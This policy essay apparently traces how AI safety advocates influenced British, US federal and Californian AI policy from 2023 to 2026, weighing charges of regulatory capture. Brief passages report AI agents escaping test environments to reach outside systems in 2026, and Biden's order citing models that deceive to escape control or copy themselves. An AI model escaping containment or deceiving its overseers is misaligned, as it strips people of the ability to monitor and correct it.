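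Some advocates still rely on quiet persuasion. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from inside the movement, argues for changing the minds of the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs determine political will. It objects that most decision-makers are "busy regulating bias and deepfakes", which is close to what AI ethics researchers feared safety advocates were telling officials. In another post, ethanelasky suggests that safety researchers ring their own representative's office, ask for the aide who handles technology and bring a memo of no more than three pages. This is an ordinary form of advocacy, although the post says the constituents aides most want to meet are current and former employees of the AI labs.

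## Britain from the 2023 taskforce to the present

AI safety advocates have a strong claim to have changed British policy in 2023. That March, Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper on AI that said only that existential risk was "high impact, low probability". By November Sunak had hosted a world summit on the dangers of advanced AI and founded a state institute to study them. But Britain still has no law on frontier models, which the Labour Party promised before it won the 2024 election.

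### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

Ministers called their approach in the white paper "pro-innovation". Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including fairness and transparency, without a new statute. The paper also discussed dangers. Among them, Punching Up (2023), a University of Sheffield site, highlighted threats to privacy and human rights and the physical harm a malfunctioning vehicle might cause.

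In April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, the technology investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. That month ministers also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. Its original purpose was to build up Britain's own AI capability. On 24 May Sunak and the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss safety. The following week all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and Sunak responded that he was "looking very carefully" at the risk. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, pointed out on 31 May that the government was still "keenly light touch".

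Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington in June and made Hogarth chair of the taskforce the same month. Hogarth turned it towards safety. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and said the summit would deal only with frontier AI. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that by October Sunak was pressing other countries to declare AI capable of "catastrophic harm". In a speech on 26 October he spoke of humanity "losing control of AI completely" but said Britain would not rush to regulate. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him.

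The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) rated Sunak's interview with Elon Musk the biggest celebrity draw. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, but no law required them to.

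### The Politico report of September 2023

Nearly seven weeks before the summit, Laurie Clarke wrote in Politico that government advisers sympathetic to effective altruism and Sunak's close contact with the heads of the AI labs had helped push existential risk up the agenda. Clarke named people and sums of money.

| Person or group | Part in British policy | Link that Clarke reported |
|---|---|---|
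| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce | Past investor in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety firm; effective altruists welcomed the appointment |
| Matt Clifford | Adviser to the taskforce and Sunak's representative for the summit | Urged an effective altruism conference in June to join government or seek secondments |
| Center for AI Safety | Taskforce partner | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
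| ARC Evals (now METR) | Taskforce partner | Its parent body had $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from a fund set up by Jaan Tallinn |
| David Krueger | Taskforce researcher | $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy; called himself "EA-adjacent" |
| Jess Whittlestone | About to advise the technology department one day a week | Head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose main funder was Tallinn's fund |

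Some of these links are much weaker than others. A newsletter in which effective altruists announced Hogarth's appointment is evidence that they took an interest in it, not that they arranged it. Clarke also mentioned a civil servant who helped teach an introductory course on AI safety, but this is weak evidence of what she did at work. The partnerships are more substantial, because three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had money from effective altruist donors when the taskforce was deciding which dangers to study first.

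The best-documented lobbying in this report was by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. In July 2023 it worked with GovAI, a research group that began at Oxford, and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper about regulating frontier models, which explored licences for the most powerful ones. According to one of the think tank's own memos, it presented the paper at No 10 to the prime minister's special advisers on AI, and two senior officials from the technology department attended. Critics of the Horizon fellowships in Washington never produced evidence this specific. The lobbying failed, however, as Britain did not adopt licensing.

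A government spokesperson disputed the article's thesis, denied that effective altruism shaped AI policy and said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees were supporting strong regulation despite industry objections. Whittlestone shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and said she had been arguing for more independent experts at the summit. GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

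At least one of Clarke's claims does not hold up. Clarke wrote that effective altruists broadly believe people should pursue superintelligence "at all costs", but in the same article attributed the letter calling for a pause to an organisation linked to the movement.

Two critics quoted by Clarke came from inside the field. Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had reservations about existential risk organisations trying to second their staff into government. He said that people with deep connections to the bodies they were trying to regulate could not be trusted as objective regulators or scholars. Andrea Miotti, then at Conjecture, thought effective altruists had become "very subservient to the AI companies" and called this a "real regulatory capture story". His complaint was nearly the reverse of the one in the headlines, because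 he thought the advocates had too little independence from the labs. He went on to found ControlAI, which now campaigns to ban what the labs are trying to build.

### Other reasons for the change

Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at the same Cambridge centre, told Clarke that existential risk think tanks had petitioned the government for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse." His account is a serious objection to the lobbying theory, because steady pressure does not by itself explain a sudden change.

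ChatGPT explains the timing better. OpenAI had released it in November 2022, and when Sunak announced the summit the following June, legislators were only beginning to consider how to respond to chatbots, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). But it doesn't explain the choice of subject. The European Union faced the same chatbots and continued with a broad law covering many uses of AI. A British minister alarmed by ChatGPT in April 2023 could as easily have focused on fraud or unemployment, so somebody had to make the case that extinction deserved a summit.

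Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). The lab heads and the advocates gave Downing Street much the same warning in the same few weeks, and the record does not show which group Sunak found more persuasive. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Clarke that talk of frontier models was a way of suggesting that large technology companies had to be involved, because they were building the models.

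Sunak also had his own reasons to take up AI safety. He wanted Britain to lead internationally on something, and the European Union was already years into its AI law, but no government had yet specialised in the safety of frontier models. He might have picked the subject with only a little encouragement. The effort he put into the summit's wording suggests that he cared about setting the terms himself.

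### Was the taskforce captured?

The critics are right that advocates tried to influence policy. Advocates wrote the open letters, briefed No 10 and went to work for the government. They also changed the government's decision, though less than the critics imply. Ministers announced the taskforce's £100 million before Sunak met the lab heads and before the extinction statement was published. Advocates therefore redirected an existing programme, and Hogarth's appointment looks like the turning point.

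Safety organisations gained partnerships, posts and prestige, and the AI companies got seats at a summit and a testing scheme with no penalties. If the dangers are real, the public gained more than either, because the state acquired people who could examine a model without relying on its maker. Hogarth told a House of Lords inquiry that he was worried about private companies defining the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he had captured policy on their behalf.

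The hardest part of the charge to prove is that the taskforce departed from the public interest. It broke no statute, and the white paper's principles stayed in place for other uses of AI. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the nearest thing to an independent verdict, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to "guard against regulatory capture", partly because open and closed model developers each wanted rules that suited them. The committee thought "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" were exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, and wanted more attention to nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. It also asked for safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", a phrase quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to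 Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes the inadvertent kind. Groupthink is closer to what Kwak describes, and the peers had good reason to worry about it because so many of the taskforce's early partners shared donors.

Politicians from the other main party have since come to value the institute. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with creating it and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. This support is evidence against a departure from the public interest, but Burnham was not wholly independent. He was quoting a letter from the institute as he spoke, and a prime minister who depends on an adviser for information about a danger cannot easily tell whether the adviser exaggerates it.

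### The promised law

In December 2023 the libertarian magazine Spiked (2023) declared, "The weirdos have captured Westminster." Even if AI safety advocates had that much influence, they did not get a law passed.

In May 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite the voluntary agreement at Bletchley. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The institute could not compel developers to give it access, and it had a reason to stay on good terms with them, since any of them could stop cooperating.

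Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new Labour government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which set out its planned legislation. *AI safety* (Rough 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, records both promises and reports that the government has introduced no legislation on the subject.

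By November 2024 Keir Starmer's ministers were facing budget cuts and looking for growth. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced Hassabis at a cabinet meeting that month, and the New Statesman dates the government's commitment to AI from that meeting. The following February, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited a government that wanted to sound less anxious about AI. Advocates preferred the old name, but they kept most of what they had asked for in 2023, because the institute continued its work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

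The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they planned a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. Neither bill had appeared by December 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they had not used it.

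In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and reached outside systems, incidents that advocates had warned about. One of them involved the AI Security Institute's own tests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who sits in the cabinet, told Parliament on 7 September that ordinary security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, and offered no frontier AI bill.

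Narayan later told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, about this claim. Buyers said the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed books risks a lawsuit from the copyright holders, but copyright law does not ban training frontier models. It also does not stop a dangerous model trained abroad from being sold in Britain.

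Narayan sounded more willing to legislate on 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, though he put more weight on expert institutions than on new laws. He noted that the early factory acts had achieved little until Parliament created inspectors to enforce them. The comparison supports the AI Security Institute, but it also weakens his argument, because the factory inspectors of 1833 had laws to enforce and the institute has none.

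MPs from three parties made much the same criticism five weeks later. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), they found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". They listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory right to examine a model, any duty to report incidents and any power to stop a release. They recommended filling each gap and called for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

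Burnham took up several of the committee's themes on 30 November, when he appeared before senior MPs with the institute's letter, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He proposed four international guardrails, including independent checks on developers, and hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out this plan and a new cabinet committee on AI, but the only bill in it concerns cyber security. Khan objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that principles are not laws.

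The following Sunday the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Reynolds argued that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it legislated alone.

### ControlAI in Parliament

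ControlAI has done more than any other group to get Parliament to legislate. It writes to members who have never heard of it to ask for a meeting, and says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office. By early May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, where they made up roughly one member in fifteen and were split almost equally between the two houses. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the campaign.

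Signing ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commits a politician to less than the group wants. The statement says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP who signs it is asking the government to keep a manifesto promise. But Miotti told California Insider that countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence altogether, and the 125 signatories cannot all be counted as supporters of such a ban.

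The campaign has produced legislative proposals as well as signatures. ControlAI wrote a full draft bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to No 10. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. MPs from several parties tabled an amendment that would recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, but the Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

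Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government refused. The Commons set a second reading for 13 November, but backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without government help.

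In writing a bill and finding an MP to introduce it, ControlAI did what Anthropic tried to do in Congress with its own draft. The main differences are that ControlAI sells nothing the bill would protect and that it published the MPs' letter itself. Sobel's work on AI also extended beyond a single issue. He chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called that month for a single AI regulator and a much wider law covering the whole AI supply chain (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

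Geo News' *AI regulations gain support from over 100 UK parliamentarians* names Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, as one of ControlAI's backers. Funding the group would be an odd way to protect that investment, because ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence would prevent Anthropic from building the product that much of the company's value depends on.

### Who gained from the missing law?

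Britain's lack of a frontier AI law meets some of the tests for capture better than the taskforce does, but it suggests capture by AI companies rather than by safety advocates. Labour's 2024 manifesto provides an independent statement of the public interest, which critics of the taskforce never had. The manifesto promised binding rules, but by 2026 the business secretary was arguing against compulsory tests. The most obvious beneficiaries of this change are the companies that would have had to obey the rules, which fits the pattern of corrosive capture.

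Whether the government was right to depart from its manifesto is still open to dispute. A manifesto is not legally binding, and ministers may break a promise for good reasons. If a British testing law led American companies to withhold their newest models, hospitals and businesses would be worse off, and the country's cyber defences might be too. Reynolds's argument is weaker if companies would accept the tests to keep their British customers, as they accept many other national rules. Nobody can be sure how companies would respond until a government introduces such a law.

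There is less evidence that the companies acted to stop the bill. Hassabis addressed the cabinet in the month it embraced AI, but no published account describes him asking ministers to drop the bill. Pressure from Washington or Labour's own desire for growth could also have stopped it. A government that fears losing access to foreign models may also do what their makers want without being asked. That gives the companies power over British policy, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is not capture unless they deliberately used that power.

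By the autumn of 2026 people in the AI labs, including Anthropic, had told Burnham that "intervention is needed", according to his account to MPs. He said those conversations, talks with other leaders and the AI Security Institute had changed his position.

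## Federal executive policy from Biden's order to Trump's reversal

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI and required the largest developers to report to the government. With the order, the United States went further than Britain, also without passing a law. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a few well-placed people can have a large effect on its text, and the next president can cancel it in a day.

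### What the order required

The strictest clauses of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were models that help non-experts make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. Such abilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the order used training computation as a temporary substitute. It required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

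Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for a model.

Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to hand over the results of "red-team" tests, in which people look for a model's dangerous flaws. But these clauses did not require developers to get a licence, and they did not let the Commerce Department stop a release, even if the test results were alarming.

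Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry for national defence. The order is most open to attack for its use of this act. A critic can fairly say that Congress never meant the act for chatbot developers, although demanding information is a much milder use of it than telling a factory what to make. Biden relied on a different law, on economic emergencies, to propose that cloud computing companies report foreign customers who train large models.

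Safety and security was one of the order's eight priorities. The others were innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Biden promised to act against dominant firms that used chips, computing power or data to disadvantage competitors, and cited discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Few of these subjects came from AI safety advocates. Much of the order built on the administration's earlier work, such as its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One expert told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the order's "broad strokes" resembled AI orders from Trump's first term. Any capture by safety advocates in October 2023 was limited to the part on frontier models.

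### RAND's drafts

Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET, a Georgetown think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. He held senior technology posts in the Biden White House until June 2022. He became RAND's president the next month, according to its profile *Jason Matheny* (2023).

Open Philanthropy then gave RAND money to spend at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used for a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. The foundation later added $2.5 million on the recommendation of Luke Muehlhauser, who also sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny was one of five trustees overseeing Anthropic when Biden signed the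 order.

In late October 2023, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. That December, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rule. This summary of Bordelon's article comes from a September 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee.

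A RAND spokesperson described its work on the order as initial recommendations for some provisions. In another reply, spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday presented it as RAND's normal business of doing research and sharing it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The two accounts are compatible, because an initial recommendation can be several pages of proposed legal text. How much of that text survived in the final order matters more, but nobody appears to have published the drafts.

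Cruz wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's centre on technology and security policy, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This is indirect evidence of RAND's influence. By then, six weeks before the signing, Alstott may already have known what the White House was planning, and ideas such as testing for biological risks were circulating well beyond RAND.

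Later accounts exaggerated RAND's role. DailyAI said RAND drafted "the final documents". The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, from March 2024, put RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy at $25 million, far above the $16 million in the foundation's records for 2023, and later needed a correction about the drafting. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it never was, and treated section 4 as a plan to control speech. The test results initially required under that section were about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, models that copy themselves and attempts to influence events, and only the last of these has much to do with speech.

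RAND's role still passes the action test more clearly than anything the Horizon fellows did, because an organisation with a large donor interested in AI risk supplied text for a government order on AI risk. It probably also passes the movement test for the reporting rule, though not for the seven other priorities. The benefit is harder to find, because the threshold exempted start-ups and reporting to the Commerce Department keeps no competitor out of the market. Cruz, however, thought the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies".

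### The chip controls

In his remark, Matheny mentioned export controls separately from the order, but critics often conflate the two. The Commerce Department issues the controls under a different law, and chipmakers such as Nvidia bear their main costs.

The evidence about personnel is stronger here than the evidence about RAND. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records released under the Freedom of Information Act showing that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

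Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Because taxpayers bore the cost, this is a weaker case of donor-paid staffing than the Horizon fellowships. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean the center's donors dictated anyone's opinions.

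The theory that safety policy helps the leading American labs fits chip controls better than it fits the executive order. The controls deprive Chinese competitors of computing power, and Anthropic asked the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them. The administration instead rescinded Biden's last rule on chip exports. But national security hawks also wanted the controls, so it is hard to say how different the policy would have been if Matheny and Buchanan had stayed at Georgetown.

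### The AI Safety Institute and Paul Christiano

The US AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known for careful work on measurement. Its job was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. In mid-December, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST in a letter that it had planned research grants connected with the institute without announcing a competition for them. RAND was one possible recipient, according to VentureBeat, which cited Politico.

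The legislators' complaint was reasonable. An agency invites suspicion when it gives money without a competition to an outside group that shares a donor with much of the field, even if that group is the best qualified. But the legislators were objecting to the procedure and did not want to close the institute. In February 2024 three of the letter's signatories, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an extra $10 million for it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

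In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had once advised Open Philanthropy and developed a widely used method of training models on human feedback. Christiano had also estimated a roughly 50% chance of disaster once AI reaches human level. Staff reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had rushed the appointment through.

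VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge", did not say whether they worked at NIST, and named nobody who had threatened to leave. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden had ordered. Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists, because NIST was used to measuring things that exist and was now being asked to evaluate hypothetical dangers.

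Raimondo went ahead with the appointments in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, summarizing an Ars Technica story, quotes her as saying that the government needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and that the appointees were "the best in their fields". The headline exaggerates Christiano's role. He became head of AI safety, while Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House official, ran the institute.

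Christiano's appointment comes closer than anything else in the federal record to what Kwak means by cultural capture. A person with strong views on catastrophic risk moved from a small social circle into the office that would decide how to measure it. The appointment also has an ordinary explanation. Few people had spent years on the technical problem the institute was set up to study, and most of those who had were worried about it. An example of a test or guideline that Christiano skewed to reflect his own fears would help distinguish capture from this explanation, but his critics were objecting before he arrived and had none to offer.

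### Cruz's request for a foreign-agent inquiry

On 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, Cruz asked the attorney general, Merrick Garland, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), whether a British organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires people to register if they do political work in the United States at the request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal, such as a government or an organisation based abroad.

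Cruz had a fair amount of evidence that GovAI was politically active. It had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and sent staff to lobby in Washington. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models cited it several times. That week GovAI was hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

An organisation is not a foreign agent merely because it is foreign and has opinions, however. Cruz's best argument was that GovAI's American branch, which he called a shell with a "virtual office", acted for the British parent. He also pointed to research collaborations with the British institute, but gave no evidence that British officials had instructed or paid GovAI to lobby Americans. He described GovAI as apparently focused on "left-wing social policy" because it listed inequality and unemployment among the risks of AI, though AI ethics researchers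 had spent the previous year accusing organisations like GovAI of neglecting those subjects.

GovAI said that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz gave the Justice Department until 12 December to produce documents. No inquiry or registration has become public since, even though Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025 and his party took over the department. The Trump administration then made a prosecution less likely. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* explains that a 2025 memo limited criminal charges under the law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, though it left civil enforcement available. GovAI plans a larger presence in Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

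### Revocation, and what survived it

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted at the time. The order was one of 78 Biden orders and actions that Trump revoked on his first day, according to Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*. Three days later he told his advisers to look for anything done under the order that hindered his own policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

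The institute survived because Commerce had set it up under older powers, though many people assumed that Biden's order had created it because it launched a day after the order's release. ARI, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, explained the institute's legal basis that week. Kelly left soon afterwards and later joined Anthropic, which did not ease suspicions about ties between safety officials and the company.

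In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, he complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The change to the institute's work was more limited. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and watch for foreign influence through rival countries' AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It stayed inside NIST as industry's main contact for testing, according to a NIST presentation (2025).

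The compulsory rule, which RAND had the best claim to have shaped, disappeared, while the voluntary testing that AI companies found useful continued. That December Trump signed another order, this one against state AI laws.

### What the quick reversal implies

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, which hardly fits Carpenter and Moss's requirement that capture be consistent or repeated. Its quick end also disproves the strongest version of the charge, that a donor-funded network controlled Washington whoever was in office. Even with fellows in both parties' congressional offices, a friendly think tank and a new federal institute, the network could not keep a single reporting rule in place under a new president.

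Trump's reversal is much weaker evidence about whether safety advocates had captured policy under Biden. New presidents routinely cancel their predecessors' orders, including those no lobby had captured, and a lobby that dominates one administration can lose its influence at the next election.

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by May the Trump administration was considering oversight much like the kind it had criticised. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA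 drug".

Hassett was not an ally of the AI safety advocates, and the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. In April it had dismissed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his arrival. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and officials complained that nobody had told them of his appointment. When people this hostile to the movement make one of its main proposals themselves, it becomes harder to argue that only the movement's influence could explain the proposal in 2023. A critic could rightly answer that Anthropic, which built Mythos and publicised what it could do, had once again raised the alarm, but the government could test the model for itself.

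Hassett did not get the drug-style approval he had sought. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported on 22 May that David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played key roles in persuading Trump not to sign an order. Eleven days later Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which takes up three pages in the Federal Register and left everything voluntary.

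| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations in training | Those the National Security Agency's director designates after classified tests of cyber ability |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Compulsory | Yes | No |
| Main departments | Commerce | Treasury, War and Homeland Security |
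| Licence needed | No | No, and the order rules out using it to create one |
| Other subjects | Jobs, civil rights, consumers, privacy and more | Cyber defence and the prosecution of hackers |

In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that the order mostly extended what companies already did. This case of influence is better documented than RAND's drafts in one respect, because Kahn reported that named people with a financial interest asked the president not to sign, and he held back. It is uncertain whether their lobbying also weakened the final text without the earlier version to compare it with.

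Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later in September, Trump added a voluntary accord with the largest companies. The institute also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found in November that the center had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI was among those that had asked the government to increase the center's funding.

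Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had informally asked the centre's staff to report to one of its own offices. Some people thought this might bring the centre more attention and money, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Without the reports, they cannot check whether anyone has pressured the testers.

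## State laws in California and New York

AI safety advocates have had more lasting success in state capitals than in Washington. They helped write laws on frontier models in California and New York. The successive drafts of these laws are public, and comparing them shows what the advocates asked for and what they lost in each round of bargaining.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that propose or help draft it, then campaign for it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. The last is not an AI safety group, and its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold large technology companies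 to account.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The bill required developers to protect such a model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan before training it. Before releasing it, they had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers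 who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

No developer needed a licence. The state attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules, but could seek the main penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a judge to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

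### Who won the amendments

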